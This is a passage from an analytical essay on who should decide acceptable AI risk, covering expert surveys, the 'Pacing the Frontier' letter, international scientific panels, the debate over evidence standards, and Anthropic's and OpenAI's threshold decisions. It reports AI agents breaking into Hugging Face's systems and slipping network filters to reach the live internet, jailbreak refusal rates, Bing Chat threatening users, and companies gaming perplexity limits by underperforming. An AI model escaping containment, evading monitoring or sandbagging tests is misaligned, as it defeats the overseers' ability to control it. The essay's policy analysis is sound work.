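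The author is much less open to doubt about what the policy should be. He thinks reasonable people can no longer doubt that AI needs some regulation. His argument values a life at $1 million, which makes a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths worth $1 trillion. He estimates that his group's strict proposals would cost the industry about $1 billion a year and the government $60 million. On these figures, a year of regulation pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a billion deaths by slightly more than one in a million. Many people will think the proposals would easily do that, but nobody has measured how much they would lower the chance. A politician who expects them to achieve nothing, or to concentrate power in a bad agency, can accept the arithmetic and still reject the conclusion.

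He does accept that politicians may refuse. In the discussion under one of his posts, he criticised campaigners who had gone around Congress to get an executive order on AI from President Biden. He wrote that advocates have to honour a refusal from legislators because going around them predictably backfires. Another participant thought Biden's adoption of the campaigners' ideas had turned Republicans against them. A decisionist would recommend honouring a refusal, but a technocrat who had learned from experience could give the same advice.

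### What surveys asked, and what they left out

One writer tried to find out more systematically what researchers think of safety cases by emailing people who were working on them. The writer published the replies alongside extracts from papers and posts. Only two people's replies appear, one of them anonymous, and the writer did not say how many people they emailed.

The researchers disagreed about whether safety cases would make AI much safer. The anonymous expert thought they would. The other respondent expected the main benefit to be clearer thinking among researchers, while a third researcher, quoted by the writer, feared that having to argue for a model's safety would bias researchers. The writer named political will as the largest obstacle to putting safety cases into law. One respondent suggested that Americans say "risk assessment" instead of "safety case", because the latter reminds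 people of slow European regulation. A new name might get the idea a fairer hearing, but it would not satisfy legislators who object to the delay itself.

Other researchers quoted there doubted that evidence would change decisions. One worried that people were designing tests that wouldn't change what anyone did even if the results showed danger. Another thought the field spent too much time on plans that require companies or governments to make serious sacrifices. Neither expected decision-makers to act on the evidence whatever it shows, as the technocratic account requires.

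The writer didn't ask who should decide how safe is safe enough. The closest thing to an answer comes from Buhl and colleagues, who list setting the bar for an adequate safety case among the technical challenges. The passage doesn't make clear whether setting that bar includes deciding how much risk may remain, which would be a political choice.

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts in fields including AI safety, critical infrastructure, weapons of mass destruction and discrimination. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), between 51% and 78% of them wanted third parties to set the thresholds for intolerable risk, and almost 97% thought it technically feasible to halt a model's development or release immediately when it breached one. The survey's corresponding author works at the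 Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on powerful AI.

The survey is the best available evidence that many experts don't want companies to set their own limits, but it doesn't show whether they think elected politicians should set them instead. A third party setting the limits could be a parliament, a regulator, a standards body or a panel of scientists. A decisionist would accept only a parliament or a regulator acting under its authority, while a technocrat would be happy with a panel of scientists.

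In February 2026, 59 AI safety leaders at a meeting on existential risk let the organisers publish their answers to a questionnaire. They most often said that advocacy, policy and governance work, and campaigns aimed at companies needed significantly more resources, while only 15% chose technical safety research. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain views, given them essays defending those views and then polled them. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the essays. The answers suggest that support for more advocacy extends well beyond two forum writers, at least among people invited to such meetings.

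A survey of the people who receive advice complicates the account of the missing conversation. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed national security leaders for *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and William, 2026), with support from the Future of Life Institute. According to the think tank's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% thought the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe had already reached or passed the most they would accept to keep pushing for American leadership in AI. One respondent expected safety to keep taking "a back seat to rapid development". If these answers are typical, many American security officials already believe the danger is serious, and something other than ignorance is holding them back. European diplomats may be less well informed, so both accounts could be right about the officials they describe.

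### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies addressed the US government in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the software developer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

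They warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They say industry, government and society may therefore need "the option to buy time", and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They do not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder points out in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that recent government restrictions on the companies' models might be the reason.

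The signatories, unlike the head of the think tank, attribute inaction to competition, which discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, although both are better off if neither defects than if both do. Teaching the players more about the danger doesn't solve the problem, because they may already understand it. They need a way to bind one another, which governments can provide.

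A letter can help with this even if politicians learn nothing new about AI from it. One signatory, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that it helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. A minister who privately worried about AI but expected the industry to fight any slowdown now knows that over a thousand of its employees would support preparing for one, and she can say so in public.

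The number of signatures doesn't show what most AI company employees think, since nobody reported how many saw the letter and declined to sign. The signatories also have interests of their own. A slowdown that binds every company would hurt each company less than slowing down alone, and could protect the companies that are ahead. But many signatories would also be slowing down their own work, which makes their support more persuasive than the same request from a rival industry.

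The letter asks for tools to slow development but doesn't specify who should decide when to use them, or how much risk would justify it. A legislature could hold that power and remain free not to use it, as the decisionist account requires, or it could hand the power to a technical agency that acts on test results. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. That would save time, but legislators might again inherit rules that the companies had drafted.

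## Scientific advisory bodies and the dispute over how much evidence policy needs

Campaigners and company employees usually approach politicians with a policy in mind. Governments have also set up two international bodies to report on AI without recommending policies. Both formally fit the decisionist account, but in practice each makes some choices that the account leaves to politicians.

### The International AI Safety Report

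World leaders who met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 asked for a shared scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and has ultimate responsibility for it. More than 30 people wrote it, and the UK AI Security Institute helped run the secretariat.

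Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The printed list includes China but not the United States. The panel gave "technical feedback only", which the writers used where they thought it appropriate. Reviewers from civil society and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also commented. The wording did not need government approval, unlike that of the IPCC's summaries. British officials removed a warning from SEAC's draft on beef, but an official who wanted to do the same here would have had to persuade the writers.

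The writers did decide which harms to cover. The first edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage as well as more extreme dangers. After consulting widely, the writers narrowed the second to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They gave their reasons, including that the United Nations' new panel would cover broader concerns and that governments had stressed frontier risks at Bletchley. Because they explained the change, a minister can see what is missing and look for it elsewhere.

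About 50 pages describe ways of managing risk. In a foreword, India's technology minister picked out capability thresholds and if-then commitments as practical approaches. Ministers are more likely to consider methods they have read about, even if those methods were described without being recommended, as happened with the IPCC's pathways for removing carbon dioxide.

### The United Nations panel

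In August 2025 the United Nations created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) call for the panel to publish a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and shorter briefs when it thinks they are needed. The panel is not allowed to cover military uses of AI.

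The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. According to the *FAQ* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, over 2,600 people from more than 140 countries applied, and the 19 women and 21 men who joined come from universities, companies and civil society. No country may have more than two members, and the United States and China have two each. The members elected two co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

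The UN General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against (Euronews, *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, 2026). The Inquirer quotes an American representative as saying "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. The panel has no formal authority to make rules or tell governments what to do. The objection makes more sense if governments will treat the panel's findings as settling policy, as they would on the technocratic account.

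Governments also disagreed about how close they should be to the panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the United Nations for 134 developing countries, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that those countries wanted a way to give the panel some guidance and a larger part in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any route for government influence. In the end, governments created no assembly of states to set the panel's procedures or approve its findings. But they can question the co-chairs up to twice a year, and a United Nations transcript records one of these briefings. The panel has also offered to take on new tasks that governments set. These arrangements could support the exchange that the pragmatic account recommends, but a discussion is pragmatic in this sense only if it can change the panel's questions or the governments' goals.

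A panel can be independent of governments and still have ties to industry. Oweke counts four panel members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleges close links between the panel and donors who financed the companies it has assessed. The General Assembly requires members to disclose conflicts of interest, but its resolution doesn't require the disclosures to be public.

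The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before a conference of governments in Geneva. Its next annual report is due in time for a second conference in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. The panel mostly keeps to its mandate in the preliminary report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). It lists subjects on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions, such as how far AI raises the risk that a non-state group will deliberately start a pandemic. But it also writes that a balanced approach would combine binding law with voluntary measures, and that a platform based at the United Nations is "one promising option" for regular talks between governments, scientists and AI companies. Both recommendations are mild, though the second favours the United Nations, which created the panel.

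The co-chairs went further at the launch. In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Ressa calls the risks "too high", a judgement about acceptable risk. Bengio says science can't guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. His statement is factual, but few technologies come with guarantees, so how much it should worry a minister depends on how much assurance she wants.

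The first brief, which followed in September, concerned an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), separates the immediate lesson, that people had overlooked basic security, from the more serious worry that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. The brief doesn't predict a severe loss of control, and it doesn't treat uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. Betz recommends this kind of hedging. But the release also announces that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is a sweeping conclusion for a brief about one incident. The panel responded within months, while an IPCC cycle of reports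 takes six or seven years, but Oweke notes that the panel's briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

A minister who finds the two bodies in agreement shouldn't count them as two independent opinions. Bengio leads or co-leads both, two senior advisers to the safety report sit on the panel, and the panel cites the safety report as a source. Bengio also campaigns for particular policies, including the if-then commitments he called for in 2023. His advocacy makes published objections from other members more valuable, though it doesn't disqualify him, since anyone who knows the subject well is likely to have views on it. The panel says its report represents a "broad consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point. Readers would benefit more from knowing which points members disputed.

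### A consensus from NeurIPS

Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who also helped to write the safety report, thinks nobody has the job of getting AI researchers to agree on how to interpret the evidence it gathers. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), he proposes that NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, take this on. He wrote the paper before the United Nations created its panel, and added a note that the panel's function was still unclear.

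He suggests three pilots: a year-round working group, a special track for papers that help build consensus, and debates at the conference with surveys of researchers' opinions before and after. One topic might be which evaluations are reliable enough for a law to require. Another is which models a law should cover, since researchers disagree about whether the computing power used in training is a good enough sign of danger.

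Bommasani takes much of his method from the IPCC. He admires how it sorts scientists into groups by expertise, lets them reach agreement by argument instead of voting, and reports remaining uncertainty in standard terms. His pilots leave out governments, which play a large part in the IPCC, and he rejects the international AI summits as a venue because politics would interfere. But he also notes that the IPCC involves governments to win their support, and that once they have endorsed a summary they should not renegotiate its content in climate talks. A statement from NeurIPS might be more independent, but no government would have accepted it in advance.

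He leaves some decisions to politicians, such as how heavy a burden to place on companies. He also avoids questions that depend mainly on ideology, such as whether regulating AI now is a good idea. But designing thresholds is less purely scientific than he suggests. Researchers can estimate how many harmless models a threshold would cover and how many dangerous ones it would miss, but choosing between thresholds also requires deciding which mistake is worse.

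Bommasani answers the objection that policy is outside NeurIPS's scope by pointing out that the conference already accepts papers on it. He tells those who think AI researchers disagree too much that climate scientists once did too, and that people who disagree about a danger can still agree on how to learn more about it. He also admits that the search for consensus may have led the IPCC to play down extreme possibilities, and that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A consensus statement could therefore be least informative about the dangers that the safety frameworks are meant to prevent, unless it also reported minority views, as Woolhouse wanted SAGE to do.

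| Question | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | NeurIPS proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses which harms count? | The writers, within a mandate from governments | The panel, except that it may not cover military uses | AI researchers |
| Who establishes the facts? | The writers, with outside reviewers | 40 experts, whom the General Assembly appointed | AI researchers |
| Who sets acceptable risk? | Governments | Governments, though a co-chair has given her own view | Not settled, since researchers would help to design thresholds |
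| May politicians decline the advice? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can political judgement reopen the question? | Governments' nominees can comment, but the writers decide | Yes, if the panel takes up new tasks from governments | Governments have no stated role |

### The case for a high standard

The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The United Nations panel uses the same phrase. Neither specifies how much evidence is enough, a question researchers had already been arguing about.

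In September 2024, Bommasani, Arora and 15 colleagues responded to the fight over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of frontier models. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, they argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They feared that major laws might do more harm than good if legislators did not understand the risks. A badly aimed law can burden harmless research and still fail to address the real danger. As an example, the researchers noted that the European Union and the Biden administration had both based rules on amounts of computing power without solid evidence for the thresholds they chose.

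They also want researchers to measure **marginal risk**, the risk that AI adds to what people could already do with existing technology such as search engines. Suppose three in 1,000 novices could make a certain poison with an AI model's help, and two in 1,000 could do so with a search engine. Restricting the model would then prevent one success in 1,000, not three. A legislature that looked only at the first figure would overestimate the law's effect. Even with the marginal figure, it would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

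Bommasani and colleagues recommended more research, more transparency from developers, systems for detecting danger early, and a "blueprint" that matches possible conditions, such as a new capability, to candidate policies. Like Karnofsky, they hoped that people who disagree about the likelihood of a danger could agree in advance on a response. Others wanted governments to have much more evidence before acting. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand the marginal risks of AI, which would rule out even modest new laws in the meantime.

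### The case against waiting

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that a high standard can stop governments from collecting the evidence they need to meet it. Much of that evidence belongs to the companies that a law would regulate. In February 2023, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers in their products, because a court might later see the documents.

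When companies can keep problems to themselves, a lack of reported problems is only weak evidence that their models are safe. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous flaw, and that a flaw would have an 80% chance of coming to light within a year if companies had to report problems, but only a 10% chance if they didn't. After a year without reports, the regulator's estimate would fall to about 2% with mandatory reporting, but only to about 9% without it. A government that waited for evidence without requiring reports could wait for years and learn very little.

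Casper and colleagues add that some harms are easier to measure than others, and that a long safe record can mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger*, for instance, flew nine times before it exploded. They also recall that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more evidence in order to delay regulation. This history is a good reason to check who is asking for more evidence, but it doesn't show that the request is wrong. Casper and colleagues also complain that five of the 17 researchers had ties to AI companies that the article did not disclose. The researchers should have disclosed these ties, because readers might have weighed the article differently, but the ties don't show that its argument is wrong.

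Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, for example by forbidding a release. Process regulation governs how they go about it, for example by making them document their tests. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, though not always a decisive one, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner.

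They list 15 goals for process regulation. Governments could set up institutes to study AI risks and require developers to register frontier models, assess their risks, allow independent assessments, and report serious incidents. Other goals include protecting whistleblowers and letting courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors. In February 2025, by their count, the European Union fully met nine of the goals and partly met five. Britain and the United States each fully met only one, by having an institute.

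Casper and colleagues may understate the burden on companies. They call the harm from wrongly requiring a company to register a model practically negligible, but this is more plausible for registration than for independent assessments. The outside review of DeepMind's scheming argument took about four person-months, which DeepMind could easily afford but a small company might not. The rules are also not wholly neutral between risks, contrary to what Casper and colleagues claim, because somebody has to decide which risks a developer must assess and which incidents are serious.

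### Which error is worse

The cut-off formula from Rudner's problem, *p* > *A*/(*A* + *B*), shows how much of each argument is right. Suppose missing a danger would do 100 units of harm, and a law forbidding the release of a safe model would do 25. Legislators should then pass the law only if they think the probability of danger is above 20%. If a mistaken ban would also do 100 units of harm, the threshold rises to 50%. Bommasani and colleagues are therefore right that a more committal policy needs stronger evidence.

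Suppose a reporting rule costs only 0.1 and, although it would not prevent the harm by itself, gives the government a one-in-ten chance of doing so. If the danger were real, going without the rule would then mean an expected loss of 10, so the cut-off would be about 1%. This supports Casper and colleagues' view that governments can adopt process rules on slight evidence.

The severity of the danger matters just as much. If a missed danger would do 10,000 units of harm instead of 100, the cut-off for the ban that does 25 falls from 20% to about 0.25%. Bommasani and colleagues tie their standard of evidence to how committal a policy is, but don't say that it should be lower for worse dangers. Anyone who demands equally strong evidence before banning a model that might help fraudsters and one that might help start a pandemic gives little weight to how much worse the second mistake would be.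 Someone who would ban a model on a very faint suspicion must believe that the ban would do little harm compared with the danger.

Calling policy "evidence-based" doesn't settle how much evidence it needs. It is also unclear what a high standard of evidence would involve in practice. Jackson and colleagues report that experts have not agreed on the state of the art in AI risk modelling, so a developer or legislator could always object that the analysis fell short.

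### Common ground and the missing decision-maker

The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. In 2024 Bommasani and colleagues already favoured reporting of harmful incidents and thought a register of capable models might help, though they wanted more study of what companies should disclose and to whom. Casper and colleagues wanted governments to require disclosure immediately. By July 2025 the difference had narrowed. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), an interview about a follow-up paper in *Science*, Bommasani said policy should speed up the production of evidence. He recommended more transparency from companies, incentives for outside testing before release and legal protection for independent testers. He also acknowledged that people had used the desire for evidence to obstruct regulation.

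They still differ over how much uncertainty should hold back substantive rules, and neither side says who should decide that. Bommasani and colleagues address policymakers, but they want the AI research and policy communities to draw up the blueprint at a series of meetings. Those communities would only propose candidate policies, which politicians could still reject. However, the article presents the high standard itself as though it were part of good scientific practice. Casper and colleagues write that any later regulation would depend on "human decision-makers acting on evidence", and they want a democratic society to have the information to deliberate. Politicians would therefore make the final decision, but Casper and colleagues don't say whether politicians or their advisers should decide how much evidence is enough.

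The Codex rule on risk assessment policy would leave that choice to politicians and their officials. Similarly, a forensic scientist can estimate how likely it is that a blood sample came from the accused, but she doesn't choose between "beyond reasonable doubt" and the lower standard used in civil cases. Legislators could write into an AI law that a credible suspicion is enough to require a report, and that a ban needs stronger evidence unless the possible harm is catastrophic. Researchers would then have to tell them which tests could meet each standard, and legislators might need to change a standard that no available test could meet.

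## How companies decided when their thresholds were reached

Anthropic first had to apply one of its own thresholds in May 2025. Legislators had not set a standard of evidence for doing so, so the company decided for itself how much evidence was enough. The United States then had no binding rules on frontier AI, as a critic of the company pointed out in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

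### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic's policy at the time grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All its models before Claude Opus 4 had run under ASL-2, with training to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and security to protect their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 required stronger protection against misuse and enough security to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Claude Sonnet 4, which launched alongside it, under ASL-2.

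Anthropic wrote in *Activating ASL-3 protections* that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed the stronger ASL-3 protections. Its policy required them anyway, because ASL-3 applied both to models that had reached the threshold and to models that Anthropic could not yet place sufficiently far below it. This rule put the burden of proof on showing that a model was safe, and it let Anthropic act on a suspicion that many months of further study neither confirmed nor ruled out.

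Following the rule was fairly easy because it did not stop the release. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had started preparing the safeguards before it needed them because it expected that models after Claude Sonnet 3.7 might come close to the threshold. A company with no safeguards ready would have had to choose between delaying its best model and concluding, as the only judge, that the model was still safely below the threshold.

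### What became of the promise to pause

Anthropic's original promise to pause was meant for that situation, but the company dropped the promise in February 2026. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, does not restore the promise. Only the conditional promises about competitors remain, and Anthropic decides whether their conditions are met. One of these promises depends on clear evidence that Anthropic leads the field. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so such evidence may be hard to find.

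People disagree about how firm the original promise was. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. His plan worked because the crew ignored his later orders. Anthropic's board, however, could change the policy, and did so when the promise became burdensome.

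### OpenAI rates a model "Critical"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* still has a rule that can stop development. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI then needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

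On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. Its staff had concluded this the night before. Like Anthropic, OpenAI acted because it could not show that the model was below the threshold. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and promised to have government agencies and safety organisations test the model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration. The federal government had not yet defined how it would review such a model.

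On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. The pause was a response to the break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra had no part. OpenAI had rated its previous models High, and its framework demands safeguards of this kind during development only at Critical. The company therefore went further than this rule required, because of an accident that its thresholds had not prevented. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays" to the company's research. However, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

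OpenAI also adopted a small if-then commitment for its own staff. If its monitoring system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the teams on call have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company had already decided that missing a breach was worse than interrupting an experiment, so the teams don't have to weigh the two during an alarm.

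In one announcement on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release. The evidence for the Critical rating was strong. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In other trials, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

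Astra's published scores reflect the wider access OpenAI plans to give defenders, not the model's ordinary settings. They therefore show how dangerous Astra could be, but not whether its safeguards are sufficient.

OpenAI's evidence on that question consisted mostly of improvements on an earlier model. When testers used tricks to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. These are large gains, but Astra still failed to refuse about one forbidden request in 12. Filters and account checks should catch some of these, and OpenAI at first limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The framework gives no number for how many dangerous requests may get through, and OpenAI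 leaves its leaders to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### A safety case that failed

The next pause came within three weeks. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent was training on a search task using a stored copy of the web when it found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI stopped that training run, and later paused all training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes a statement in which the company said its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

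This is better evidence for safety cases than anything in the reviews of DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI had written down its assumption, so when it turned out to be false, everyone could see which conclusion no longer followed. Because an agent that visits a chatbot does little harm by itself, a busy company without a written argument might have fixed the filter and carried on.

But OpenAI also decided when the argument was sound again. It told reporters that it would resume training "only when we are confident" that it had additional safeguards (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Training resumed on 1 October, after an 11-day pause (Radar Digital, 2026, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*).

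On 28 September, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should be required to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described safety cases as rigorous as those for aircraft as still an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. In November, OpenAI described a fuller system in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model needs a safety case and a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

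These rules partly address the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI developers write safety cases only when a model is finished. A review before each stage leaves the company more options than a review just before release. But the reviews take place inside OpenAI, and a safety case that only its author has accepted has the same weakness that Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod safety case.

### Six weeks or three days

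Anthropic's next slowdown came after the company raised its own standard, found that it fell short, and chose to delay training. No threshold triggered the delay. On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic had recently decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment than it had at that time. He adds that no safety incident prompted the decision.

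Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are so close together. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, the delay would use up half its lead. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' work continued during the delay.

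Both figures could be right, since one concerns what Anthropic loses from the delay and the other what everyone else gains. A company acting alone may give up a lot while delaying AI progress very little. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress that nobody can check against experience, and it leaves out any benefit from Anthropic improving its security. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post also objected that Anthropic was doing more than delaying, because it was moving a significant number of researchers to safety work.

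Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about how much danger would remain. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland thinks getting the risks that low would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his optimism and hardly argues for it. These objections matter for the promise to stop, because the promise depends on Anthropic changing its own opinion.

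### Measuring progress by perplexity

If delays by one company achieve little, companies need to slow down together, which requires a common measure of each company's progress. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the limits would rise as confidence in safety grew, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be or what would count as passing the check.

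To judge when a model has reached a limit, OpenAI suggests using **perplexity** alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester shows it a passage one piece at a time and records the probability, *p*, that the model gave to each piece that actually came next. For a passage of *N* pieces,

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*), where *p*ₙ is the probability of the last piece.

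Suppose a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. The model's average uncertainty is the same as if there were four equally likely options for each word. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on progress would set a minimum perplexity that no model may go below until its developer has passed the safety check.

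The measure is attractive because it gives a single number, needs no human graders, and tends to improve smoothly as developers train larger models. By contrast, a test such as OpenAI's hacking benchmark stops being useful once a model scores 100%.

However, a limit based on perplexity alone would leave a large gap. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, so it lowers perplexity directly. Reinforcement learning teaches it to complete tasks, and can make it a much better hacker without making it any better at predicting the next word. A company that reached the limit could therefore keep making its model more capable by shifting effort to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's pauses in August were in reinforcement learning, so the limit could steer companies towards the kind of training that OpenAI had just found hard to contain.

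Companies could also game the measure, perhaps without being dishonest, because models divide text into pieces in different ways and the division affects the result. If two models each assign a sentence a total probability of 1 in 10,000, but one divides it into four pieces and the other into eight, their perplexities are 10 and about 3.2. Engineers can correct for this by counting characters instead of pieces. It is harder to catch a company that trains a model to do slightly worse on the test passages while leaving its other abilities intact.

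Perplexity can still be useful, especially alongside other tests. But engineers can't choose a measure on technical grounds alone, because each measure favours some companies over others, depending on how they train their models, and leaves some dangers outside the agreement. A perplexity limit mainly restrains pretraining, while a limit on hacking scores would restrain any method that makes models good at hacking. American regulators made a similar choice when they assessed rBST by its effect on people who drank the milk and left out its effect on the cows. Millstone would call this kind of choice substantive risk assessment policy, which the Codex rule gives to accountable officials. OpenAI has proposed its measure in public, which is better than settling the matter with other companies in private. But OpenAI would be subject to the limit itself, and it doesn't represent the people the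 limit is meant to protect.

### Expert, decision-maker and interested party

In each of these episodes, the company judged whether the condition was met and then chose the response. OpenAI gave the White House information and promised to let government agencies test Astra, but no public body appears to have had a vote.

| Episode | What the written policy required | What the company did | Part of public bodies |
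|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | ASL-3 unless the model was sufficiently far below the threshold | Added the safeguards and released the model | None in the decision |
| OpenAI, August and September 2026: Astra | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development and before release | Slowed development, then judged the safeguards sufficient | OpenAI informed the White House and promised to let government agencies test the model |
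| OpenAI, September 2026: internet access | The same, with a safety case that assumed no live internet access | Paused for 11 days and decided when to resume | None in the decision |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Amodei cited no requirement, only a new and higher standard | Delayed pretraining by at least six weeks | None in the decision |

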